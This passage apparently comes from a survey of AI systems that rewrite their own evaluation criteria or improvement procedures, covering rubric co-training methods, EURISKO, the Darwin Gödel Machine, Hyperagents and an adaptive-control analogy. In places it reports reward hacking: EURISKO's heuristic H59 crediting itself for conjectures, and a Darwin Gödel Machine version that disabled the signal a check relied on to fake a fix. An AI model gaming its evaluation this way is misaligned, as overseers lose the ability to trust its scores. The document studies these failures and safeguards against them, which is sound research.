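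Consider four drafts of the sales report and four possible criteria, each used alone:

| Criterion | Draft A | Draft B | Draft C | Draft D | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Converts all amounts to euros before adding them | Yes | Yes | No | No | 0.25 |
| Contains at least one chart | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Adds złoty to euros without converting | No | No | Yes | Yes | 0.25 |
| Has an even number of words in its title | Yes | No | Yes | No | 0.25 |

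Two of the four drafts meet the first criterion, so its reward is $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. All four contain a chart, so the second criterion's reward is $1 \times 0 = 0$.

The third criterion reverses every score from the first. Drafts A and B now score 0, and the faulty drafts C and D score 1. A policy trained on these scores would learn to mix currencies. But the reward is still 0.25, because replacing $\bar v$ with $1-\bar v$ leaves $\bar v(1-\bar v)$ unchanged. The criterion about the title also earns 0.25, although it has nothing to do with quality. The discriminability reward measures how well a rubric separates responses, but not which responses are better.

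DynamicRubric therefore adds anchors: lists of older responses with a known ranking. The rubric writer doesn't see these lists when it writes criteria. The judge applies the criteria written for the current responses to the ranked ones as well, and the rubric writer earns more when the resulting scores follow the ranking. Let $S_a$ be the score of the response ranked $a$-th. The anchor reward adds one term for every pair in which response $a$ ranks above response $b$:

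$$R_{\text{anchor}}=\sum_{a<b}\frac{\ln\sigma(S_a-S_b)}{2^{a-1}\,(b-a)},$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The denominator gives the most weight to pairs near the top of the ranking and to close neighbours. If the top response scores 0.5 higher than the second, that pair contributes −0.47. If the verdicts are reversed, it contributes −0.97, so the reversal is no longer free.

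The anchors come from Nectar, a public dataset with seven ranked responses per prompt. DynamicRubric's developers do not describe these rankings as human, and Nectar comes from Starling-7B, a project on training with AI feedback. The anchors therefore tie the criteria to a ranking from outside the loop, but that ranking may not reflect people's judgments. If it favours longer answers, for instance, the anchor reward will tend to preserve that preference.

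### How much the anchors and updates helped

Removing either reward made the rubric writer's judgments less accurate. Across six benchmarks that test whether an evaluator prefers the better response, the full method averaged 58.1%. It averaged 56.9% without the anchors and 52.7% without the discriminability reward.

The anchors' contribution of 1.2 points seems small for something meant to prevent reversed verdicts. One likely reason is that the rubric writer starts with some guidance, since it is a pretrained model and its prompt tells it to phrase criteria so that "yes" means good. The ablation shows that this starting point held up reasonably well over one limited period of training, but not that the criteria would keep the right direction over many rounds without anchors.

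The developers also prove that raising the two rewards raises a lower bound on the average score gap in the right direction. But the proof assumes that good performance on the anchors limits the errors on the policy's own responses, so the ablation is more useful evidence.

A separate experiment tested whether the criteria need to keep changing. After one round of training for both the policy and the rubric writer, the policy's responses had changed. The researchers then trained the rubric writer further on responses from either the original policy or the updated one. The updated policy's responses helped more, and the original policy's responses sometimes made the rubric writer worse. The researchers also trained the updated policy with either the previous rubric writer or the newly updated one. The updated rubric writer improved the policy on all four writing and conversation benchmarks,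 and the previous one produced smaller gains.

This is good evidence for updating the criteria at least once. It covers only two rounds, though, so it is weak evidence of what would happen after twenty.

The policy trained with DynamicRubric also beat one trained with fixed rubrics from a much larger, 235-billion-parameter model. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of responses to everyday instructions, its win rate was 67.1%, compared with 58.5% for the fixed-rubric policy and 38.5% for the untrained model. On Arena-Hard 2.0, which uses harder prompts, the win rates were 21.0%, 15.7% and 9.0%, respectively. The ranking held when GPT-4.1 replaced the original benchmark judge. But the larger model wrote its rubrics from the prompt alone, without seeing any responses, and was not trained to write them, so the fixed-rubric policy's lower scores can't be attributed entirely to its criteria staying fixed.

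*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* gives an example of how training changed the criteria produced by a rubric writer. Two responses estimated the angular momentum of Hurricane Florence, and one relied on an implausible rotation speed. Before training, the criteria covered whether each response used the required format, showed its steps, used the correct formula and stayed on topic. Both responses met all the criteria and tied at 15 points. After training, the criteria covered the values used, the physical model and the calculation of the rotation speed, and the better response scored 53 points while the other scored 24.

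Tencent now uses a model trained with DynamicRubric to answer all queries sent to WeChat Search's AI answering feature, which handles tens of millions of requests a day. In a live comparison with the previous production model, it produced statistically significant increases in search volume, time spent and positive user behaviour, but Tencent did not publish their sizes. The test compared two complete models, so it doesn't isolate the effect of changing criteria, and more time spent searching doesn't necessarily mean better answers. The deployment does show that the method can produce a model good enough for a very large service.

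The rubric writer doesn't control the anchors, but Tencent refreshes them between versions so that the criteria can follow new objectives.

### Other sources of direction

A system can also decide which responses its criteria should favour without an outside ranking. *EVOLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) trains a single Qwen3-8B model both to answer prompts and to write rubrics, switching between the two roles every 50 steps, while a smaller judge stays frozen. The main version treats the model's later responses as better than its earlier ones, and gives the rubric writer a higher reward when its criteria score the later response higher.

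This needs no labels, but it assumes that training improves the responses. If the policy starts to game the judge, its later responses will game it more, and the rubric writer will earn rewards for criteria that favour those responses.

The co-trained model averaged 69.3% on twelve benchmarks, compared with 68.3% for a version that trained the rubric writer first and then froze it. The co-trained model scored higher on six benchmarks and lower on the other six, and most of its advantage came from AlpacaEval and the coding benchmark HumanEval+. Changing other settings, such as how often the model switched roles, moved the average by a similar amount. The evidence that it helped to keep updating the rubric writer is therefore weaker here than in RuHarness's ablation.

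Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, keep most of this design but change the timing. Their method, RACE, starts retraining the rubric writer when too many groups of responses receive high, nearly identical scores, and stops when retraining brings little further gain. It also collects cases where varied responses received almost the same score and trains the rubric writer on them.

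For each such case, RACE takes the responses that the old rubric scored highest and lowest. It rewards new criteria for widening the gap between the two scores and penalizes them for reversing it. This reward can therefore sharpen the old rubric's judgments but doesn't encourage correcting them. In about 5% of the stored pairs, the original gap was below 0.025, so the order that the new criteria must preserve was close to arbitrary.

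RACE averaged 73.0% on eight benchmarks, compared with 71.3% for EvoLM, and scored higher on every one. The comparison leaves out HumanEval+, where EvoLM had one of its strongest results. The gain also depends on the settings. RACE's average fell to 71.4% when Chen and colleagues used shorter training phases or filtered out fewer uninformative groups.

Even with these updates, all responses received the same score in 24.5% of RACE's response groups, and in nearly all of those groups that score was at least 0.8. Changing the criteria slowed the loss of useful score differences but did not stop it.

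*SkillCoach* (Zhu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) revises rubrics more conservatively. It evaluates how well agents use skills, which are written procedures that may include scripts. A task's rubric checks whether the agent chose the right skills, followed their steps, combined them in a workable order and checked the result. A separate test determines whether the agent completed the task.

After the agent has attempted a task several times, a model uses some of the attempts to propose a small patch to the rubric. The patch can require stronger evidence for a point, add an example of what does not count, or specify that one step must come before another. It can't delete a critical step or bypass the outcome test. The model can't see the attempts held back for validation or approve its own patch. A gate accepts the patch only if it improves the rubric on the held-back attempts without weakening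 any basic safeguard.

Zhu and colleagues checked the results against human references. Revision raised the rubrics' coverage of the key points from 71.6% to 83.7%, and their consistency in filtering the agent's attempts from 82% to 96%. These measurements are more direct evidence of the criteria's quality than a higher agent score would be, since an agent can improve for other reasons.

The five systems differ most in the last column of this table:

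| System | What changes | What stays fixed | What gives the criteria a direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| RuHarness | Diagnostic criteria and harness | Model weights, task scoring, validation gate | Success or failure on tasks |
| DynamicRubric | Rubric writer and policy | Judge; anchors within a training run | An outside ranking of responses |
| EvoLM | One model that answers and writes rubrics | Judge and training schedule | Later responses count as better |
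| RACE | The same, plus the timing of updates | Judge | The old rubric's own scores |
| SkillCoach | Each task's rubric | Outcome test, critical steps, validation gate | Evidence from held-back attempts |

RuHarness and SkillCoach can detect a wrong criterion because evidence outside the rubric can contradict it. DynamicRubric can detect one when the error shows up in the anchor rankings. EvoLM and RACE are less protected against wrong criteria because their main reference comes from the loop itself.

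### Criteria become more specific

Several of these systems shifted from broad labels toward concrete checks. Li and colleagues classified any criterion of 40 characters or fewer, such as "Keyword Frequency", as a label. Labels made up 21.9% of the criteria Qwen3-8B wrote before training and 0.3% of those it wrote afterward. The share of criteria containing a specific expected value rose from 6.9% to 19.3%. In RACE, labels fell from 20.9% to 9.9%, and criteria with expected values rose from 10.1% to 18.0%.

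Specific criteria are easier for a small judge to apply. In EvoLM's rubric for a question about the largest area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 48, the check for the answer 144, mentioned earlier, carried 80% of the weight. The judge only had to look for that number instead of following the mathematics. But the rubric writer had to work out the answer first, and a wrong answer would have made the rubric penalise correct responses.

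Criteria that look more useful don't always come with a better policy. In one version of EvoLM that had no reward for correct formatting, the share of rubrics that followed the required format fell from over 85% to 23%. Yet that version's policy averaged 69.5% on benchmarks, slightly more than the 69.3% of the main version, whose rubrics were 99% valid. Someone who tracked only the policy's benchmark scores would not have noticed that most of the rubrics no longer followed the format.

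### Similar scores from different criteria

Flexible criteria improved performance in these tests. The strongest evidence comes from RuHarness, where freezing the rubric lowered scores on unseen tasks by 9.3 points, and from DynamicRubric's comparison of current and stale rubric writers. Predictability has received much less attention. The evaluations of RuHarness, DynamicRubric and RACE report how well the final systems perform, but not whether repeated runs from the same starting point arrive at the same criteria.

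A comparison across two papers suggests that training the same system twice may not produce the same evaluation criteria. Chen and colleagues trained their own version of EvoLM and examined it after the same number of steps as the original. On five benchmarks that both papers report, the original averaged 60.7% and the new version 61.0%. But the original's criteria averaged 112 characters and were almost never mere labels, while the new version's averaged 60 characters and 11.8% were labels. The two groups may have used different test prompts, and small differences in their code could also matter. Still, the original would have been a poor guide to the new version's criteria, even though their scores were nearly the same.

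The wording of a prompt can have a similar effect. With EvoLM's main prompt, the number of criteria per rubric stayed around three or four. With an alternative prompt, it rose slowly from about five to seven over the first 700 steps, then jumped to almost twelve by step 900, though nothing in the training schedule changed at that point. Li and colleagues suggest that the policy had improved so much that only finer criteria could distinguish between its responses. This is plausible, but the jump would have been harder to predict than to explain afterwards.

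In the two settings RuHarness examined, the top ten criteria soon had little in common with the run's initial list, but lists from consecutive rounds eventually became more alike. Late in a run, the current list may therefore predict the next one well, even though the first list would have predicted either poorly.

In RuHarness, an edit prompted by an unexpected criterion still has to pass the fixed gate. In DynamicRubric, EvoLM and RACE, the criteria determine which responses training reinforces, so an unexpected criterion can change the model directly.

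A direct test would be to run the same loop several times from one starting point and save the rubrics at regular intervals. The same judge could then apply each saved rubric to a fixed set of outputs. If rubrics from different runs ranked the outputs differently, the runs' criteria would differ in substance. Differences in wording would matter much less if the rankings matched.

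## Agents that rewrite their own improvement procedure

RuHarness rewrites its criteria every round but always turns them into edits the same way. Some agents can also change that step by rewriting their improvement procedure, the prompts and code that turn past results into the next proposed change. In the notation from the first section, such an agent rewrites $P$, the function that generates candidates, but may leave the retention function $R$ unchanged.

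New criteria might make the sales agent look for currency errors. A new procedure might make it reread the last ten reports before it proposes a change, or keep notes on which earlier changes helped. Editing the procedure affects every later proposal, so the benefit or harm may take several rounds to appear.

### EURISKO

The idea is more than forty years old. Lenat (1983) describes EURISKO, a program that searched for new concepts in fields such as set theory, chip design and a fleet-building war game. It used rules of thumb called heuristics, which could also modify other heuristics. In one case, EURISKO replaced AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions. The new version passed a quick relevance test much more often but was actually relevant no more often than before. EURISKO deleted it and added a rule against that kind of change.

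Each heuristic in EURISKO had a worth of up to 1,000. H59, one of the first heuristics the program wrote, soon reached 999. Lenat found that whenever a highly valued conjecture appeared, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Ordinary safeguards would not have helped, because the heuristics had full access to the program's code and could have changed the safeguards too. Lenat eventually moved a small part of the code to where the heuristics could not change it.

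Lenat had also wanted EURISKO to improve its control code, which decided what to work on next, but its changes to that code always led to bugs. One reason Lenat gives is that EURISKO wasn't good enough at programming. Language models have removed much of that obstacle because they can program much better.

### One full cycle

The Darwin Gödel Machine, the self-editing coding agent from the first section, tests each change by experiment, unlike the theoretical Gödel machine it is named after, which would first have to prove that a change was beneficial. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, extend the design to tasks other than coding. Both systems repeat the same four steps:

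1. The system picks one or more parents from an archive of earlier versions.
2. Each parent writes a modified copy of itself.
3. An evaluator runs the copy on a set of tasks and scores it.
4. If the copy compiles, the system adds it to the archive with its score.

A copy doesn't need to beat its parent to enter the archive. An edit that only improves the agent's logs, like the one in the first section, could therefore survive and make a later repair possible. Most of the selection happens when the system picks parents. In *Hyperagents*, version $i$ has the weight

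$$w_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-\alpha_{\text{mid}})}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n_i},$$

where $\alpha_i$ is its score, $\alpha_{\text{mid}}$ is the average of the three best scores in the archive, and $n_i$ is the number of working copies it has already produced. The chance of selection is the version's weight divided by the sum of all weights. In an archive of four versions, this might give:

| Version | Score | Working copies so far | Chance of selection |
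|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 4 | 15% |
| B | 0.55 | 0 | 59% |
| C | 0.50 | 1 | 22% |
| D | 0.20 | 0 | 3% |

The best version has already had four chances to produce something better, so the system now favours B. Even D has a small chance.

The two systems differ in the second step. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a model with a fixed prompt reads the agent's code, the log of an attempted task and the test results, then describes one improvement. The agent implements that improvement in its own code. As the agent gets better at coding, it also gets better at making these changes, but it can't edit the prompt used to choose them. Getting better at a task other than coding, such as writing poems, doesn't make an agent better at editing its code.

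Zhang and colleagues therefore put two parts into one editable program, which they call a hyperagent. The task agent does the task, and the meta agent edits the whole program, including itself. The initial meta agent receives little more than the location of past results, the number of iterations left and an instruction to modify any part of the code. The researchers kept it this simple so as not to limit what it could become.

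### What a hyperagent may edit

| Editable | Fixed |
|---|---|
| Prompts and the code that reads the model's answers | The evaluator and the task data |
| Tools, memory and logging | The underlying language model |
| Error handling and the order of steps | The total number of iterations |
| The number and arrangement of model calls | Parent selection, except in one experiment |

Each iteration also has a time limit. Zhang and colleagues give three reasons for the fixed parts: safety, preventing the agent from gaming its evaluation, and keeping runs comparable. Fixing parent selection also helps isolate the effect of self-editing. The researchers hide the test tasks from the agents until the final evaluation, but acknowledge that an agent could still game the training tasks.

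An evaluator that an agent cannot edit can still depend on something the agent can edit. The developers of the Darwin Gödel Machine described such a case in 2025. They wanted the system to fix a fault in which the agent reported using tools it had not used, and wrote an automatic check for the fault. One version got a perfect score by disabling a signal that the check relied on, without fixing the fault.

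Hyperagents can edit how they log their work, so an evaluator that scored an agent's logs would have the same weakness. The main evaluators in *Hyperagents* score results instead, such as whether code passes its tests or how well a simulated robot moves.

### Results by domain

Zhang and colleagues ran each method five times and reported medians. In the paper-review tasks, the agent read a machine-learning paper and predicted whether a conference had accepted it. In the robotics tasks, it wrote a reward function, which a separate program used to train a simulated four-legged robot. The agents practised writing reward functions for walking, and the test was to write one that made the robot raise its torso as high as possible.

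| Method | Paper review, accuracy | Robotics, score |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0% | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0% | 0.000 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine with hand-adapted instructions | 59.0% | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents, initial meta agent frozen | 0% | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0% | 0.116 |
| Hyperagents | 71.0% | 0.372 |
| Existing fixed solution | 63.0% | 0.348 |

The initial agent scored 0% on paper review because its answers weren't in the required format, not because the underlying model couldn't judge papers. At one point, an evolved agent accepted 99% of papers and was right 49% of the time, which implies that guessing would score about 50%. Compared with guessing, the hyperagents' gain is closer to 20 points than to 71. The score also measures agreement with past decisions rather than the quality of a review, and the model may have memorised some of the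 published outcomes.

The version with a frozen meta agent, which couldn't change its improvement procedure, did significantly worse than the hyperagents in both domains. However, its procedure was the deliberately simple one that every run started from, and in paper review it usually failed to fix even the answer format. The Darwin Gödel Machine with instructions hand-adapted to the task is a stronger baseline, and the hyperagents' lead over it was not statistically significant in either domain.

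In robotics, the hyperagents almost always found reward functions that made the robot jump, while the hand-adapted system often found ones that only made it stand tall. The methods ran for the same number of iterations but may not have used the same amount of compute, because evolved agents could call the model more often within each iteration.

The hyperagents had no advantage in coding. Their score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, while the original Darwin Gödel Machine's had risen from 14.2% to 30.7%. The original machine's fixed instructions were written for coding, so it was hardest to beat in that domain.

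### What the agents added

Several hyperagents built tools for their own improvement procedure. One recorded scores across versions and checked whether the recent average was rising. Another kept a memory file with explanations of past failures and plans for the next edit. A third tracked how often each answer occurred and warned the meta agent when one answer dominated. This warning identified an agent that accepted 99% of papers, and that agent's accuracy rose to 63% after a correction.

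The warning is a new diagnostic criterion that the agent wrote for itself. Hyperagents can therefore change their diagnostic criteria as well as their procedure, but the score that affects parent selection still comes from outside the agent.

The memory file from one run also records an overcorrection:

| Version | Papers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 25% | 63% |
| 64 | 53% | 61% |
| 66 | 94% | 52% |

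Version 55 of the reviewing agent was too harsh, and version 64 was more balanced, but version 66 accepted nearly everything. The meta agent attributed this to phrases in the prompt such as "critical yet fair" and replaced them with explicit reasons for rejection and a target rejection rate of about 60%. The correction for harshness had caused a larger error in the opposite direction, which is the kind of instability defined in the first section. The fixed accuracy score helped to reveal the error. If the agent had also been free to redefine a good review, it could have recorded the leniency as progress.

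### Does a better procedure transfer?

A higher task score doesn't prove that the improvement procedure got better, since the task agent may just have accumulated good edits. To separate these explanations, Zhang and colleagues moved hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and robotics to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad-level math problems. They froze each meta agent, let it produce up to 50 new task agents, and measured how much better the best one was than the starting task agent.

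| What they transferred | Median gain in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 points | 0 to 13 |
| Task agent only | 10 points | 0 to 56 |
| Meta agent only | 62 points | 55 to 66 |
| Both | 63 points | 54 to 63 |

Nearly all of the benefit came from the meta agent. Agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine gained nothing when transferred in the same way. These results are the best evidence in *Hyperagents* that the procedure itself improved, and not just for one task. The size of the gain is less informative, because the starting agents again scored 0% for using the wrong format.

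The advantage also shrank in longer runs. When the meta agent could keep editing itself for 200 iterations, hyperagents with transferred code reached 64%, compared with 61% for those that started from scratch, and the difference was not significant. The transferred procedure gave the agents a head start but may not have raised the level they eventually reached. In all these experiments, progress levelled off within a few hundred iterations.

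Zhang and colleagues also combined a transferred meta agent with ProofAutoGrader, an existing human-built grader. After 200 iterations, accuracy on the full grading benchmark rose from 56.1% to 60.1%. Much of the gain came from partly correct solutions, which the original grader had too often marked as completely right or completely wrong.

### Letting the agent choose parents

In a preliminary experiment, Zhang and colleagues also made parent selection editable. The system first picked parents at random, then the newest version's code chose them from the whole archive. Editing parent selection is closer to changing an acceptance criterion than the other edits, because almost every working copy enters the archive and parent selection determines which copies have descendants.

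| Parent selection | Average test score over both domains | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Random throughout | 0.428 | 0.407 to 0.432 |
| Random at first, then editable | 0.491 | 0.387 to 0.512 |
| Fixed formula written by people | 0.532 | 0.384 to 0.586 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, so the experiment shows that an agent can rewrite parent selection without ruining the search, but not that doing so improves it.

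Within the first few iterations of all five runs, the agents replaced random selection with a version of the upper confidence bound, a standard rule that adds a bonus to options the system has tried less often. Later edits varied more. In some runs the agents rewarded diversity or recent versions, and in several they increased exploration when scores stopped changing. Someone who knew the field could have predicted the first change, but probably not the final formula.

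The evaluator still set the scores, so an agent couldn't give itself a higher one. But it could in principle have written a selection rule that favoured its descendants regardless of their scores, much as H59 took credit for conjectures. *Hyperagents* describes no such rule in this experiment.

### Forecasting an edit before testing it

In *Predict Before You Modify*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) added a forecaster to the hyperagent cycle. Before the system tests an edit, a language model reads the proposed code change, the parent's results and the archive, and predicts the outcome of each task. For coding tasks, it assigns probabilities to four outcomes: the agent's code passes the tests, its code fails them, the agent doesn't finish, or it finishes without producing any code. If the predicted total, corrected for the forecaster's past bias, is below the parent's actual score, the meta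 agent receives the forecast and can revise the edit once. The system then tests the edit regardless of the final forecast.

The forecaster can also change. Every five generations, the meta agent proposes new code or instructions for it, and the system compares the old and new forecasters on the next five edits. The new forecaster replaces the old one only if it predicts results on individual tasks more accurately and, after average bias is removed, predicts the total score at least as accurately. The definitions of the outcomes and the measure of accuracy never change.

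For coding, that measure is the Brier loss,

$$\ell=\sum_{c}(p_c-o_c)^2,$$

where $p_c$ is the predicted probability of outcome $c$, and $o_c$ is 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the others. A perfect forecast scores 0. Giving all four outcomes a probability of 25% always scores 0.75, and complete confidence in the wrong outcome scores 2.

In one example from Xie and colleagues, an update lowered the loss on later edits from 0.617 to 0.595. This is only slightly better than guessing, and a forecaster would get about the same loss by always giving the actual outcome a 33% chance and splitting the rest equally among the other outcomes.

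Across five coding runs, the proposed forecaster beat the current one in 19 of 28 comparisons on later edits. If each comparison were a coin toss, a result at least this good would occur about 4% of the time. Xie and colleagues also tested the first and last forecasters from selected runs on edits from the first five generations. The last forecasters had 8.7% to 24.4% lower loss, depending on the domain. Records of those early edits may have shaped the last forecasters, so the 28 comparisons are the cleaner test.

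Much of the accuracy seems to come from estimates of how hard each task is. One evolved forecaster started from the rate at which earlier versions had solved each task. For a programming exercise called Beer Song, the update lowered the predicted chance of success from 57% to 32%, and the agent's code did fail its tests. In a separate test on 15 edits for paper review and robotics, giving the forecaster the code change reduced its loss by 16% for paper review and 20% for robotics, compared with giving it only the parent's code and past results. The edit itself therefore improved the forecast, but much of the forecast didn't depend on it.

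Some consequences are easier to foresee. One edit left a line of instructions outside its quotation marks, which broke the agent's code. The forecaster gave every task an 88% chance of not finishing. The meta agent then repaired the error, and the resulting version solved 11 tasks.

The forecasts also seemed to help the search. On 166 coding tasks that the system had not used for editing or selection, the selected agents improved on the initial agent by a median of 13.25 points, compared with 5.42 points for ordinary hyperagents. But a full run with the forecaster used more than three times as many tokens. Some of the benefit may also have come from letting the meta agent reconsider its edits. When Xie and colleagues compared the best scores over the course of each run, the forecaster led a version that reconsidered every edit without forecasts by 4.4 points, with a confidence interval from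 −6.5 to 9.3.

These results support a limited form of predictability. Given the current agent and a specific edit, a model can forecast the next set of results somewhat better than chance, and its forecasts can improve with experience. Xie and colleagues didn't test whether anyone could forecast the agent's state twenty edits later from its starting code. The tasks and the definition of success were also fixed, so the results don't show how accurate forecasts would be if the agent could change those too.

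### The evaluator stays outside

The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) concludes that, in limited settings, systems have improved how they produce later updates, but that nobody has shown self-improvement that reliably accelerates. The transfer test in *Hyperagents* is one such limited success. In the main experiments with hyperagents and with the added forecaster, people chose the tasks and the scoring, and the agent could not change either.

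H59 and the version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that defeated its check both interfered with the evaluation because they could edit something the evaluation relied on. Nobody had meant to give them that access. The parent-selection experiment deliberately gave agents some control over which versions would have descendants, but it kept the scores fixed. None of these modern experiments tested an agent allowed to rewrite both its improvement procedure and the evaluator that scores the results.

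## Why changing criteria make behaviour harder to predict

When an agent can change the standard used to judge its work, an error in one round can become part of the standard for the next. A model with two variables illustrates how this affects predictability, though its numbers don't come from any real agent.

### A two-variable model

The retailer wants the sales agent's summaries to have 100 words. Let $q$ be the number of words by which the current summary exceeds that length, and let $c$ be the excess that the agent's criterion prefers. In each round, the agent closes a share $a$ of the gap between them, where $q'$ is the value in the next round:

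$$q' = q + a(c-q)$$

With a fixed criterion, $c$ never changes. If $c=0$ and $a=0.5$, a summary that starts 40 words too long is 20 words too long after one round, 10 after two and 5 after three. The excess settles at $c$ from any starting length and for any $a$ between 0 and 2, so one can predict where it will end up from $c$ alone.

Now suppose the agent also updates the criterion, using its recent summaries as a guide. The criterion moves a share $b$ of the way toward the length it sees plus a bias $B$:

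$$c' = c + b(q+B-c)$$

The bias could come from a judge that prefers summaries somewhat longer than the ones it reads (the next section covers measured sources of bias). Suppose $a=0.5$, $b=0.2$ and $B=70$ words, and $q$ and $c$ start at zero. In the first round, the criterion rises to 14 words while the summary stays the same. In the second, the summary rises to 7 words and the criterion to 25.2. The summary gets longer to meet the criterion, and the longer summary then raises the criterion further.

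Subtracting the first equation from the second shows how the gap $d=c-q$ changes:

$$d' = (1-a-b)\,d + bB$$

The gap settles at $bB/(a+b)$, which is 20 words. The summary moves by $a$ times the gap, so from then on it grows by $abB/(a+b)$, or 10 words, every round, and the equations set no limit on its length.

An anchor adds a pull back toward the original limit. With anchor strength $k$, the criterion's update becomes

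$$c' = c + b(q+B-c) - kc.$$

At rest, $q$ equals $c$ and the bias balances the pull, so $bB=kc$ and $c=bB/k$. With $k=0.1$, that is 140 words.

| Round | Excess words, fixed criterion | Excess words, adaptive criterion | Excess words, adaptive with anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 36 | 32 |
| 10 | 0 | 86 | 64 |
| 20 | 0 | 186 | 103 |
| 50 | 0 | 486 | 136 |
| 100 | 0 | 986 | 140 |

With the anchor, summaries stop growing at 240 words. That is still more than twice what the retailer wants, so the anchor doesn't remove the bias. During the first five rounds, summaries from the anchored and unanchored loops differ in length by only a few words, so a short trial would barely distinguish the two. DynamicRubric's ranked responses anchor its rubric writer in a similar way.

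The agent wouldn't detect the problem from its own measurements either. From about the fourth round, the summary is always 20 words short of the criterion's target length, whether it has 150 words or 600. The summary's length therefore drifts without any instability in the error the agent measures.

The same equations can also produce instability. Suppose the agent overcorrects, with $a=1.5$. If the criterion is fixed, the gap changes sign and halves in every round, so it shrinks towards zero. The gap also shrinks towards zero if the summaries stay the same and only the criterion changes, with $b=0.8$. But when both change, the gap is multiplied by $1-1.5-0.8=-1.3$ in every round, so it changes sign and grows by 30% each time. A developer who tested the two updates separately would find both stable and miss this instability.

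A real summary wouldn't grow forever, because readers would complain and a judge may prefer longer text only up to a point. In the model, $B$ would then shrink as $c$ rises. The summaries would settle at a length that depends more on the judge's preferences than on the retailer's.

### How small errors affect a forecast

If someone knew $a$, $b$ and $B$ exactly, the adaptive loop would be as predictable as the fixed one, but in practice the bias has to be estimated. An error of 10 words in that estimate doesn't affect the forecast for a fixed criterion, which doesn't use $B$. For the adaptive criterion, it makes the forecast for round 50 wrong by 69 words, and the forecast error grows by another 1.4 words in each later round. With the anchor, the forecast error never exceeds 20 words.

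Random errors accumulate too, even without a bias. Set $B=0$ and consider the weighted average of the two variables,

$$m=\frac{bq+ac}{a+b}.$$

The updates bring $q$ and $c$ together but leave $m$ unchanged. If a random error shifts the criterion, $q$ and $c$ therefore meet at a new length, and the updates do not return them to the old one. With the values above, 71% of each error becomes permanent.

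Suppose each update of the criterion contains an independent random error with a standard deviation of 10 words. Some errors cancel out, so the standard deviation of the summary's length grows with the square root of the number of rounds, reaching about 50 words after 50 rounds and 100 after 200. With the anchor, the effect of each error eventually fades by about 7% per round, and the standard deviation levels off at about 18 words. With a fixed criterion and errors of the same size in the summaries themselves, it levels off at about 12.

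Repeated runs of the unanchored loop would therefore diverge even if they started with the same checklist and agent. One run's history would be of little use in predicting where the next would end up.

### Robust and adaptive control

Engineers encountered a related problem decades ago in control theory, which studies how to steer a system, such as an aircraft, using measurements of its behaviour. Robust control uses a fixed controller designed to work acceptably across a stated range of conditions, while adaptive control uses a controller that adjusts its own parameters as it runs.

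The early motivation came from autopilots, as Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021) explain in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*. Aircraft respond differently at different speeds and altitudes, so a controller with constant settings might work well in only part of that range. A method from 1958, the MIT rule, compared the aircraft's response with a desired response and adjusted a parameter $\theta$ to reduce the error $e$:

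$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=-\gamma\, e\,\frac{\partial e}{\partial\theta},$$

where $\gamma$ sets the speed of adjustment. Engineers found that this rule could make the system unstable, especially when the adjustment lagged behind the measurement. Researchers then developed adaptive laws that they could prove stable. The early proofs assumed, however, that the engineer knew the form of the system's equations and was uncertain only about the values of some parameters.

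Outside disturbances break that assumption. A simple heating controller shows how. Let $x$ be the difference between a room's temperature and its setting, $g$ the strength of the heater's response, and $v$ the effect of a constant draught. The controller increases $g$ whenever there is an error:

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=-gx+v,\qquad \frac{dg}{dt}=\gamma x^2$$

Without a draught, the temperature error falls to zero and $g$ stops rising. With a draught, the error shrinks to about $v/g$ but never reaches zero, so $g$ keeps rising. After a long time $t$, $g$ is roughly $(3\gamma v^2t)^{1/3}$, which grows ever more slowly but has no upper limit.

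This is parameter drift. As in the summary model, the measured error does not reveal the drift, and here it even shrinks as $g$ rises. But a real heater responds with a delay, so the temperature will start to oscillate once $g$ is large enough.

In 1982 and 1985, Rohrs and colleagues published counterexamples showing that the existing stability proofs were not enough. According to Annaswamy and Fradkov, the adaptive laws could fail when a system had bounded disturbances or unmodelled dynamics (behaviour that the designer's equations leave out). The 1985 simulations showed the kind of drift described above. The counterexamples show that a stability proof applies only to the kinds of uncertainty it includes, not that every adaptive controller is unstable.

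One solution was to add a correction term to the adaptive law. Some versions penalise large parameter values, which pulls the parameters back much as $-kc$ pulls back the criterion for summary length. Others keep the parameters within a fixed range.

### When the inputs reveal too little

A controller can also perform well with the wrong parameters if its inputs don't vary enough to expose the mistake. Suppose a measurement equals $\theta_1\phi_1+\theta_2\phi_2$, where $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ are input signals and the true parameters $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are 3 and 1. If both inputs always equal 1, the measurement is always 4. The parameters −50 and 54 fit equally well, so a disturbance could push the controller's estimates that far without increasing the error. If $\phi_1$ then changes to 2, the correct prediction is 7, but the drifted parameters give −46.

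Engineers therefore look for persistent excitation, meaning inputs that keep varying enough to reveal all the parameters. For a vector of signals $\phi$, the formal condition is that some window length $T$ and some $\alpha>0$ satisfy

$$\int_t^{t+T}\phi(\tau)\phi(\tau)^{\mathsf T}\,d\tau\;\ge\;\alpha I$$

for every starting time $t$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. In the example, the condition fails while the two inputs are always equal. Annaswamy and Fradkov describe results in which sufficient variation, relative to the size of the disturbance, keeps the parameters bounded even without a correction term.

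Without that variation, an adaptive controller can perform well for a long time and then produce a short burst of large errors. In one example, disturbances slowly move a parameter to the edge of stability, where the output starts to oscillate. The oscillation provides the missing information, so the parameter readjusts and the output steadies. This cycle can repeat. A long record of small errors is therefore weak evidence that such a controller is close to the right settings.

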